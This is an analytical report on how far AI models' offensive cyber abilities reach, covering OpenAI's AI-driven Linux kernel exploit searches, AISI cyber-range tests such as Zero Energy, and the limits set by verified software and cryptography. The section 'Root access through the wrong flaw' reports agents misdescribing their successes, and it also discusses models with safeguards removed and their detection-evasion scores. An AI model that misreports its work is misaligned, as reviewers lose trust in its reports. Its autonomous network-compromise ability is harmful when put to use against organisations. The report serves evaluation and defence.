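OpenAI had searched the kernel with weaker models during the summer. Punto Informatico reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber found 24 flaws in June. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 privilege escalations in July, at a cost of $513,690.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Privilege escalations | Cost | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 24 | Not reported | Not reported |
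| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 | $513,690 | About $3,090 |
| October | GPT-6 Cyber | 948 | $1,213,430 | About $1,280 |

The number of flaws found appears to have grown almost fortyfold in four months, but OpenAI's three runs were not a fair test of the models because they did not all use the same budget, scaffold and kernel version.

OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much in October as in July. If GPT-5.6 Sol's finds had grown in proportion to spending, it would have found about 390 flaws on the October budget. Even that estimate is generous, because new flaws turn up more slowly as a search goes on. The larger budget therefore explains well under half of the 948 flaws, and something else must account for the remaining 550 or more. The same calculation isn't possible for the June run.

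The scaffold also changed during the year. After an early run, OpenAI tightened the rules of the exploit-writing task and added another check on the results. These changes would, if anything, lower the count, but a team that keeps working on its system has probably improved it in other ways too.

Before his discovery, Heelan had tested o3 on a kernel flaw he already knew. The model found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs when given 3,300 relevant lines, but only once when given the longer file of 12,000 lines. How someone divides up the code can therefore change a model's success rate several times over.

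The same experiment also contains a cleaner comparison of models than OpenAI's. In 100 runs each with identical code and instructions, o3 found the known flaw 8 times, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it 3 times, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it. The gap between o3 and Sonnet 3.7 could easily be chance, but the gap between o3 and Sonnet 3.5 is unlikely to be. This supports the claim that stronger models find more flaws, but the evidence covers only one flaw and models that are now old.

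In October, OpenAI used the latest kernel. Since the summer versions, maintainers had fixed flaws, which left fewer for GPT-6 Cyber to find, but programmers had also added code with new flaws. The added code can hardly explain the result, because more than four fifths of the 2.8 million lines would have to date from after July to account for the whole increase, assuming new code contains flaws at the same rate as old code.

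Other companies had also searched the kernel by then. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had written privilege-escalation exploits for Linux on its own, some relying on subtle timing errors. The 948 flaws therefore remained after at least some earlier searches with strong models, although it is unclear how much of the kernel those searches covered.

Refusals further complicate the comparison. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* describes an OpenAI test with requests for exploit development, privilege escalation and similar tasks. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%, and GPT-5.6 Cyber, the security version released in August, 95%. These differences mostly reflect how often each model refuses. OpenAI can run its own models without the usual restrictions, and the 166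 exploits suggest that it did so with GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.5-Cyber may have been credited with only 24 flaws partly because it refused to write exploits for others.

GPT-6 Cyber was probably better at this work than its predecessors, because extra spending and new code leave much of the increase unexplained. The scaffold may account for some of the unexplained part, but how much is unknown. OpenAI could find out by running GPT-5.6 Sol on the October kernel with the October scaffold and budget. If it found 800 flaws, AISLE's case that scaffolds are important would look much stronger.

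### Ten techniques that experts had not seen

OpenAI examined a sample of 166 exploits and found at least ten techniques that its researchers believed to be new. It showed them to outside experts on kernel exploitation, who did not know them either. ENTER.CO reports that five were "data-only" techniques, in which the attacker changes information that the kernel relies on without making it run different instructions. Another used type confusion, which makes a program treat one kind of data as another. OpenAI withheld the details for safety reasons.

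The sample is the same size as the July run's total, so it may consist of GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits. If so, the older model had already invented new techniques, and the finding doesn't show what GPT-6 Cyber added.

Spider's Web connects the techniques with the common sceptical argument that models have read vast amounts of code and security writing and may only reproduce known patterns. Taken literally, this argument is wrong if the ten techniques are really new, because there was no pattern to copy. A milder version could still be true, since data-only attacks and type confusion are both established families, and a new technique may combine familiar parts in an order nobody had tried. Human experts mostly work this way too, so the milder version gives no particular reason to expect models to stop at the human level.

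Someone may also have used the techniques before in secret. Governments and companies that trade in exploits do not publish their methods, and a few outside experts cannot know all of them. Still, a model that arrived at an unpublished technique independently would have done more than repeat its training data.

New techniques matter especially for the ceiling on exploitation. Developers design mitigations largely against the attacks they know about, so a kernel flaw that looks unusable today may become usable once someone finds a way around those mitigations. A model that invents techniques can therefore write exploits for more of the flaws already found.

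### Root access through the wrong flaw

The agents sometimes misdescribed their successes. In an early run they claimed 200 privilege escalations, but human reviewers found that 20 of these had used an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. The exploits worked, but fixing only the assigned flaw would have left the exploited one open.

Such mistakes make a count of distinct flaws unreliable. If an agent claims success with flaw A but has used flaw B, A may be harmless, and B may appear in the list twice or not at all. OpenAI added a check that each exploit uses the intended flaw, but its published results include no error rate for the October run. At the early rate of one in ten, about 95 of the 948 would be doubtful. The errors also suggest that flaws were plentiful, because agents trying to exploit one unknown flaw stumbled on a different one 20 times.

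### What ExploitGym measures

Mythos Preview had made the same kind of substitution on ExploitGym. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes the benchmark's 898 tasks, each based on a real vulnerability. The model receives the vulnerable program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to turn that input into a working exploit. A second AI agent judges whether the exploit depends on the given flaw. The model does not have to find the vulnerability, so the scores are relevant only to a ceiling on exploitation.

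GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1%, by OpenAI's own measurement. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* quotes OpenAI describing this as a 51% relative improvement. The difference is 16.4 percentage points, or about 147 more flaws if OpenAI used the whole benchmark.

Scores that OpenAI published at different times may not be comparable. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported scores of 25.95% for GPT-5.5 and 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. GPT-5.5-Cyber's score was higher than the one its successor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, received in November. Either the newer specialised model was worse at exploiting flaws, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's other results, or the company had changed the test or its settings. Time limits alone can have a large effect on scores. *ExploitBench* (2026), the paper on the Chrome test, reports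 that ExploitGym's creators allowed two hours per task, or six for the best models, and counted a single attempt.

GPT-6 Cyber failed on more than half of the tasks, but some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. If a perfect model would score 65%, as Epoch AI assumed, GPT-6 Cyber is already three quarters of the way to the maximum. One more gain of 16.4 points would bring a model to 64.9%. Its successors could then level off on ExploitGym within a year while continuing to improve on harder targets.

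### What outsiders have confirmed

OpenAI chose the kernel, built and ran the system, and counted the results, which it published a day before releasing the model. It has a commercial interest in reporting a high count. The security researchers who review each exploit, patch and severity rating before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers also work for OpenAI.

Maintainers had fixed 61 of the flaws by the end of the ten days. Each fix provides some outside confirmation that there was a bug. It is weaker evidence for the exploit, because maintainers can fix a bug without testing whether it gives an attacker full control.

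Another company's discovery also makes OpenAI's account more believable. The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”* reports that Xint Code, an AI tool, found a kernel flaw after about an hour of searching, and that its exploit worked reliably across Linux distributions. If an hour of searching can find a serious privilege escalation, a search costing more than a million dollars could plausibly find hundreds.

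Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still oversees its releases, has come closest among the kernel's developers to giving a verdict. On 8 November he mentioned "various AI fixes" in a recent release and wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which he called "lovely if true". He was describing the general flow of work and did not assess OpenAI's 948 flaws. A shrinking backlog also does not mean that the kernel is running out of flaws, because OpenAI still had reports to send.

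Searching the kernel again after repairs would give better evidence, but as of November 2026 there is no public record of such a search. Suppose OpenAI used the same model, scaffold and budget again after maintainers had fixed all 948 flaws. If the agents found only 30 more in the old code, the October search had come close to the limit of what this system can find. If they found 600, the October search had run out of budget well before reaching that limit.

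OpenAI expects that within a few years, leading models will probably be able to find whatever vulnerabilities a software project contains. In effect, it predicts that the skill limit will disappear, leaving only the supply limit. In the kernel, successively stronger models would then find fewer and fewer old flaws, even with ample budgets, but the number found rose between July and October.

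## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks: tests that models outgrew

Each exploit that OpenAI's agents wrote for the Linux kernel gives an attacker control of one machine. To attack a company, an attacker usually also has to learn which machines are on the network, steal passwords or other credentials, move from one machine to the next, and change plans when something fails. A cyber range tests these skills, which counting flaws does not measure. It is a simulated computer network in which testers give a model a goal and record how far it gets.

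The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built several ranges and tested models from different companies on them. It does not sell models, so it has less reason than Anthropic or OpenAI to want a high score.

Ranges are more relevant to a ceiling on carrying out attacks than to one on finding flaws. In AISI's early ranges, the designers planted a chain of weaknesses, so a model never had to discover a flaw that nobody knew about. Ranges also test several skills at once. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that when a model stalls, how far it got does not by itself show whether it lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

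### The Last Ones

The Last Ones range simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. An attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial site, but it got stuck in the site's office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

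In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes between the two versions of Mythos Preview about a quarter of the time, even if they were equally good. Cooling Tower provides better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed it before and the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

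As with exploits that take many steps, a small gain in per-step reliability can double the number of completed attacks. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that got each step right 96.3% of the time would finish 3 attempts in 10, and one that did so 98.4% of the time would finish 6 in 10.

The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly completed the full simulation. That left little room for any successor to score higher. The Last Ones also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which someone had already given it access.

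### Success and the token budget

Testers limit how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model may use per attempt. In March, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, raised this limit on a set of narrow tasks. Each tests a particular skill, such as working out how a program operates without its source code.

Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. If B is the number of tokens allowed per attempt, the success rate is approximately

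a + b log₂ B,

where a and b are constants, so each doubling of the budget adds about b percentage points. The formula can hold only over a limited range, because no success rate can exceed 100%. Steady gains therefore require exponentially more effort, as Böhme and Falk found with fuzzing.

That effort was still cheap for language models. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million. No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

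#### Whether the curve flattened

AISI wrote in April that Mythos Preview was still making progress at the range's limit of 100 million tokens and would probably have gained from a higher limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by AISI researchers, compared five models on The Last Ones. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off at a low score. The newer version of Mythos Preview, unlike the one AISI described in April, had also levelled off, at a high score but short of full completion.

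McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if, over the last doubling of the budget, it grows at a rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Five runs of 32 steps contain 160 steps, so one more step in one run would have raised the average by about 0.6 points over that doubling, or about 2 points per tenfold increase. By this measure, none of the newer Mythos Preview's runs gained a step between 50 million and 100 million tokens.

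This is a sign of a limit, but only on continuing a single attempt. The unfinished runs were probably stuck, and starting again might have worked better than continuing them with more tokens. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed 99% of the time. AISI and Irregular measure this trade-off by the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. On a defended network, starting again is riskier for an attacker because each failure may alert someone.

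McFadyen and colleagues compared ten models on 71 narrow tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models solved harder tasks, succeeded more consistently and used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. A test with a low token limit can therefore miss much of the progress between model generations, and performance that looks flat at 2 million tokens may rise again at 20 million.

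### Time horizons and doubling times

AISI also uses its narrow tasks to estimate how fast models are improving. It rates each task by the time a human expert would need, then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. AISI said in May that it was unclear whether they were an exception or part of a new, faster trend.

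A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. AISI also recalculated the February trend leaving out each model in turn, and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Estimate of November 2025 | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 5.0 months | February trend, slowest result with one model left out | 5.3 times | 28 times |
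| 4.7 months | Estimate of February 2026 | 5.9 times | 34 times |
| 4.1 months | February trend, fastest result with one model left out | 7.6 times | 58 times |

The trend also depends on the token budget. For models released over the previous year, AISI's *More compute, more capability* found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. AISI did not express this as a doubling time, but if the doubling time at the smaller budget were 4.7 months, it would be about 2.9 months at the larger one, or 17-fold growth in a year.

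Budgets matter this much because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that a model uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14.

Projecting these trends a year ahead can give very different answers. With a starting horizon of 2 hours, the 8-month doubling time gives just under 6 hours, and the 4.7-month one gives about 12. With a starting horizon of 14 hours, 17-fold growth gives about 240 hours, or six working weeks. The projections differ only in the budget and the period used to fit the trend.

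The measurements are also weakest for long tasks. Only six tasks in the suite that AISI described in May take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the small budget. Human experts had been timed on just over a third of all the tasks, and AISI relied on expert estimates for the rest. The 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the May suite, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, it comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the data.

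Newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. As with the S-shaped curve, exponential growth so far would look almost the same whether the ceiling was near or far. AISI says its fitted trend is neither a prediction nor a law. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, which makes the recent pace more credible but doesn't show whether it will continue.

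### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results for its hardest range so far, Zero Energy. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI chose not to plant a route to the goal, so a model had to find weaknesses the designers had left by accident.

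Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes Zero Energy, a simulated network that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research sections each have their own installation of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. The protections include a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for suspicious activity.

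Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told it to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research section and gave it no hints. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, and in this network an attacker could reuse it to gain control of the research machines.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
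| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its twelve successes in a row imply, with 95% confidence, that its true success rate in these conditions is at least 78%. GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes imply a rate of at least 76%.

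Besides applying known tools, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools as they went. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, and it makes Zero Energy more relevant than The Last Ones to the search for unknown vulnerabilities. But the successes do not show how many new vulnerabilities the models found, because a route into a network can depend on a badly chosen setting as well as on a mistake in software.

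AISI, which built the test, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI kept raising its forecasts during the year, but models still improved faster than it expected. This is a reason to distrust confident predictions that progress will soon plateau, though it does not show where the plateau is.

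### How the test differed from a real attack

The most serious problem was a mistake in the range's router that let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected internal services without first breaking into an externally exposed machine, a step AISI had meant to test. AISI calls this a position of "assumed compromise". The result is evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but little evidence of how often they could get in.

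AISI had also switched off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well on the simulated machines. One of these, Credential Guard, shields login secrets in memory from an attacker who has taken over the computer, and it might have blocked some of the routes to the administrator's password hash. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so the models may have been able to use known flaws that a company with up-to-date software would have fixed.

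The network's automated protection was running, but there was no security team or AI system to respond to an intrusion. A median run of more than 15 hours would give a real team time to notice something. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that the lack of defenders matters. It reports that the model scored 52% on tasks that involve evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although it did better than Sol at attacking networks and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra may therefore have improved least at evading detection, which Zero Energy did not test.

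The models' safeguards against cyberattacks were off too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that with safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards limit who can use an ability, not whether the model has it, so their absence matters for estimating the danger to companies but hardly at all for locating a ceiling.

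Other differences could have made the task harder or easier. The network was small and ran entirely on the fictional company's own machines, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services. It had no employees to trick and no forgotten old systems, though both often help attackers. The models had no internet access, so they could not look anything up. The goal was also narrow, while a real intruder might need to find particular research files, copy them off the network and remain unnoticed.

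Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. He also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own. The NCSC urged organisations to review their old risk assessments and expects comparable open-weight models during 2027.

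### Why a full score is only a lower bound

AISI describes the Zero Energy results as a minimum for the models' abilities. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person guiding the model could all improve its performance, and the new behaviour led AISI to suspect that the models could do more than the test had recorded. A full score also has a statistical limitation. Suppose that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty d with probability

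P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − d))).

The chance of twelve successes in twelve runs is P¹², which keeps rising towards 1 as θ increases. A model moderately better than the task requires could produce this result, and so could a vastly better one, so the result puts a lower limit on θ but no upper limit. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures put only an upper limit on its θ, and do not show whether it was close to succeeding. Zero Energy's success rates therefore rank GPT-5.6 Sol below the two Astra models but do not show by how much.

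The lower bound also applies only to the range as AISI ran it, with the router mistake and the disabled protections, so it does not cover attacks that begin outside a network or face a security team.

Time and cost can still reveal progress after the success rate reaches 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra was about 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, and its successful runs cost about 60% less. These gains matter to an attacker who wants to attack many networks, but they do not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra could solve a harder range that GPT-6 Astra could not.

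As GPT-6 Astra's ExploitBench scores showed, a model can get a full score on one test and do badly on a harder one. The model also scored 100% on two of Irregular's sets of narrow tasks, one on attacking simulated networks and the other on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85%, respectively. Yet Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two sets could no longer measure improvement, and the full scores did not indicate whether the model was near a limit.

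Tests of this kind now quickly become too easy for the best models. In July, Constantin (2026) quoted David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* as saying that the company's AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater has an interest in this claim because Armadin sells AI-based security testing, but AISI's experience is similar. AISI limits its narrow tasks to 2.5 million tokens partly because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a time horizon. Building the Zero Energy range took five months, and at a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models' time horizon roughly doubles in that period.

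AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of Zero Energy and to test models starting from outside the network and from inside it. In April it said that future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. A harder range could provide evidence of a ceiling if successive models levelled off well below 100%, larger budgets and fresh attempts did not help, and human experts showed that the remaining attacks were possible.

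## Proved software and encryption: where mathematics may set a limit

A limit that follows from mathematics would be permanent, whereas cyber range scores that have stopped rising may rise again when a better model arrives. Mathematicians have proved one such limit for the analysis of programs in general, and engineers have proved that certain programs are free of whole classes of flaws. Encryption also rests on mathematics, but nobody has proved the most important claims behind it.

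### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about questions on what programs compute, such as "does this program ever reveal a password?" No single procedure can answer such a question correctly for all programs, unless the answer is the same for every program. Formally, let φₑ be the function that program e computes, and let P be a set that contains some computable functions but not all of them. Then no algorithm can decide, for every e, whether φₑ is in P.

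The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect detector of programs that print a password. To learn whether a program A ever stops, they could write a second program that runs A with its output hidden and then prints the password. The second program prints the password if A stops and not otherwise, so the detector could tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

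A perfect vulnerability searcher for all programs therefore cannot exist, but finding flaws in a particular program such as Firefox does not require one. Rice's theorem does not rule out a searcher that settles the question for any number of particular programs, or one that sometimes misses a flaw or gives no answer. It also assumes a machine with unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state a program can reach. In practice there are far too many to check, since even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

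The theorem is also less of an obstacle to attackers than to defenders. An attacker can confirm a flaw by triggering it once, and with unlimited time could find any flaw by trying every input. A defender needs a proof to confirm that a program has no flaws, because there is always another input to try.

### seL4, a kernel with a proof

seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating system core that leaves jobs such as storing files to ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, proved that its C code does only what a precise specification allows. They used Isabelle, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. It follows from the proof that the kernel's C code never writes past the end of a buffer and never crashes, provided that the proof's assumptions hold.

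Testing and ordinary use had already uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144. Anyone who saw only the test results would have thought the kernel had far fewer defects than it did, like the first searcher in the hypothetical program with 100 flaws.

The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof took some 200,000 lines and about 20 person-years, including work on tools. At the same rate per line, the Linux kernel's 40 million lines would need about 920 million lines of proof and 92,000 person-years. This estimate is optimistic, because seL4's designers kept their kernel small and simple so that they could verify it.

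The 2009 proof assumed, among other things, that the compiler (which turns C into processor instructions), the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler there. Other proofs showed that the kernel keeps programs from reading each other's data, but they did not cover timing. A program can sometimes learn a secret without reading it directly, by measuring how long an operation takes.

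Flaws have since turned up in what the proofs leave out. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a hardware flaw that let ordinary programs on many Intel processors read the kernel's memory. seL4's developers had to add a workaround, although their code was correct. Release notes for seL4 13.0.0, from 2024, describe a crash in a multicore configuration that the proof does not cover. They also describe a cache problem on Arm processors that left old memory contents readable after the kernel had cleared them.

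The specification is another weak point. A proof shows that code matches its specification, but not that the specification is correct. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

The verified code therefore contains almost no flaws, and a more skilled searcher gains nothing by reading it again. A stronger model could still look for mistakes in the proof's assumptions or in the unproved programs running on the kernel.

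### Memory-safe languages

A proof like seL4's is impractical for most projects. An easier way to reduce the number of vulnerabilities is to write in a memory-safe language such as Rust, whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. In *Rust in Android* (2025), Google's Jeff Vander Stoep reported one potential memory-safety vulnerability, fixed before release, in about 5 million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The shorter time people have had to search the Rust code can hardly explain a difference of several thousand times.

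The protection has gaps. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. Such a program has to communicate with the hardware through raw memory addresses, which the language's checks do not cover. Rust therefore lets programmers mark code as "unsafe" and take responsibility for it, and other languages have similar exceptions. The error was in one of these unsafe operations, and it let a customer's virtual machine write outside its permitted area, into the monitor's memory.

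An attacker could easily have used this flaw to crash the monitor, but Mythos Preview did not manage to take control through it. Carlini and colleagues withheld the product's name because its maintainers had not yet fixed the flaw. One example is too few to tell how common such errors are, but it suggests that a searcher should look in the unsafe parts of the code, since they usually make up a small share of it.

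Memory-safe languages also do nothing about most logic flaws, such as a missing password check.

### Proofs written by AI

Models can also write proofs that software meets its specification, which could leave fewer flaws to find even as searchers get better at finding them. Software verification suits models well because a proof checker accepts or rejects each attempt mechanically. A hundred failed proofs therefore use up only computing time, whereas a person has to sort through false vulnerability reports.

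In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, where automated tools do much of the proving, 44% in Verus, a system for verifying Rust code, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the proof. On an older Dafny test that asks only for the proof, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. The tasks are mostly short, self-contained functions, so the results are little evidence of how well models would do on a kernel whose parts all depend on one another.

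A larger example followed in 2026. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* how a colleague had Claude translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. Claude also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan describes having an AI agent attack the result with fuzzers. The agent found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on, and a way to crash an archive reader that nobody had verified.

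This is the same pattern as in seL4, with a small fraction of the human effort. Even if models cut the labour of verification to a hundredth of seL4's rate, a proof for all of Linux would take about 920 person-years. Developers are more likely to start with small, exposed components, such as code that reads files from strangers. People would also have to check the specifications, because a model that writes both the specification and the proof could leave the same thing out of both.

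### Encryption rests on problems believed to be hard

Encryption protects data by making an attacker solve a problem that seems to take an impossible amount of computing. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product, or proved that none exists. Public-key systems let strangers communicate privately without first sharing a secret. A proof that any such system is secure would also settle P versus NP, a famous open problem in mathematics.

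Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that no amount of computing can break the one-time pad, an old encryption method that combines a message with a random secret key of the same length, used only once. But the two sides must first share secret keys as long, in total, as all the messages they will ever send, so the method is impractical for most internet traffic.

Everything else depends on an estimate of the effort needed to break it. In *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, a thread on a cryptographers' mailing list, Westerbaan (2023) wrote that people had misjudged this effort before because they did not know of some algorithm or trick. He added that for some problems there may be no much faster method, in which case even a future AI would make no difference. A faster method would help an attacker break encryption much as a vulnerability helps one break into software, but nobody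 knows whether such a method exists.

#### HAWK and AES

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that the company's researchers had used Mythos Preview to improve attacks on two algorithms. One was HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break much of today's public-key encryption. The US standards institute, NIST, was considering HAWK as a future standard.

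| Version of HAWK | Estimated cost of an attack before | Estimated cost after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | About 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | About 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | About 8 × 10³¹ times |

At a billion steps a second, 2³⁸ steps take less than five minutes and 2⁶⁴ take almost 600 years, so the smallest version lost its protection. The two larger versions kept theirs, since 2¹⁰⁸ steps take about ten million years even at a billion billion steps a second. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the computation the attack needs still grows exponentially with key size, and that the attack does not extend to lattice cryptography in general. It also reports that Mythos Preview developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours.

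The other target was AES, the most widely used cipher when sender and receiver already share a key. AES scrambles data in 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on key length. The new attack works only on versions with fewer rounds, which cryptographers study to see how close attacks come to breaking the full cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, but in both cases a model made progress on a problem that specialists had already examined.

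#### The lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Several new encryption systems rely on the difficulty of finding the points closest to the origin. These include two NIST standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes encryption faster and keys smaller. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic credited unreleased Claude models with the results.

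The main paper gives a new attack on some structured-lattice problems, which would require a large quantum computer to run. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by independent cryptographers, describes the attack's running time as quasi-polynomial. An exponential attack's running time grows like 2^(cn), where n is the size of the problem and c is a constant. A quasi-polynomial attack's running time grows like 2^((log₂ n)^k), where k is a constant, and this growth is far slower once n is large. At the sizes people use, a quasi-polynomial attack can still take much longer than an exponential one, as an invented pair of attacks shows.

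| Size n | Exponential attack, 2^(n/5) | Quasi-polynomial attack, 2^((log₂ n)³) |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2¹⁰² | 2⁷²⁹ |
| 2,048 | 2⁴¹⁰ | 2¹³³¹ |
| 8,192 | 2¹⁶³⁸ | 2²¹⁹⁷ |
| 32,768 | 2⁶⁵⁵⁴ | 2³³⁷⁵ |

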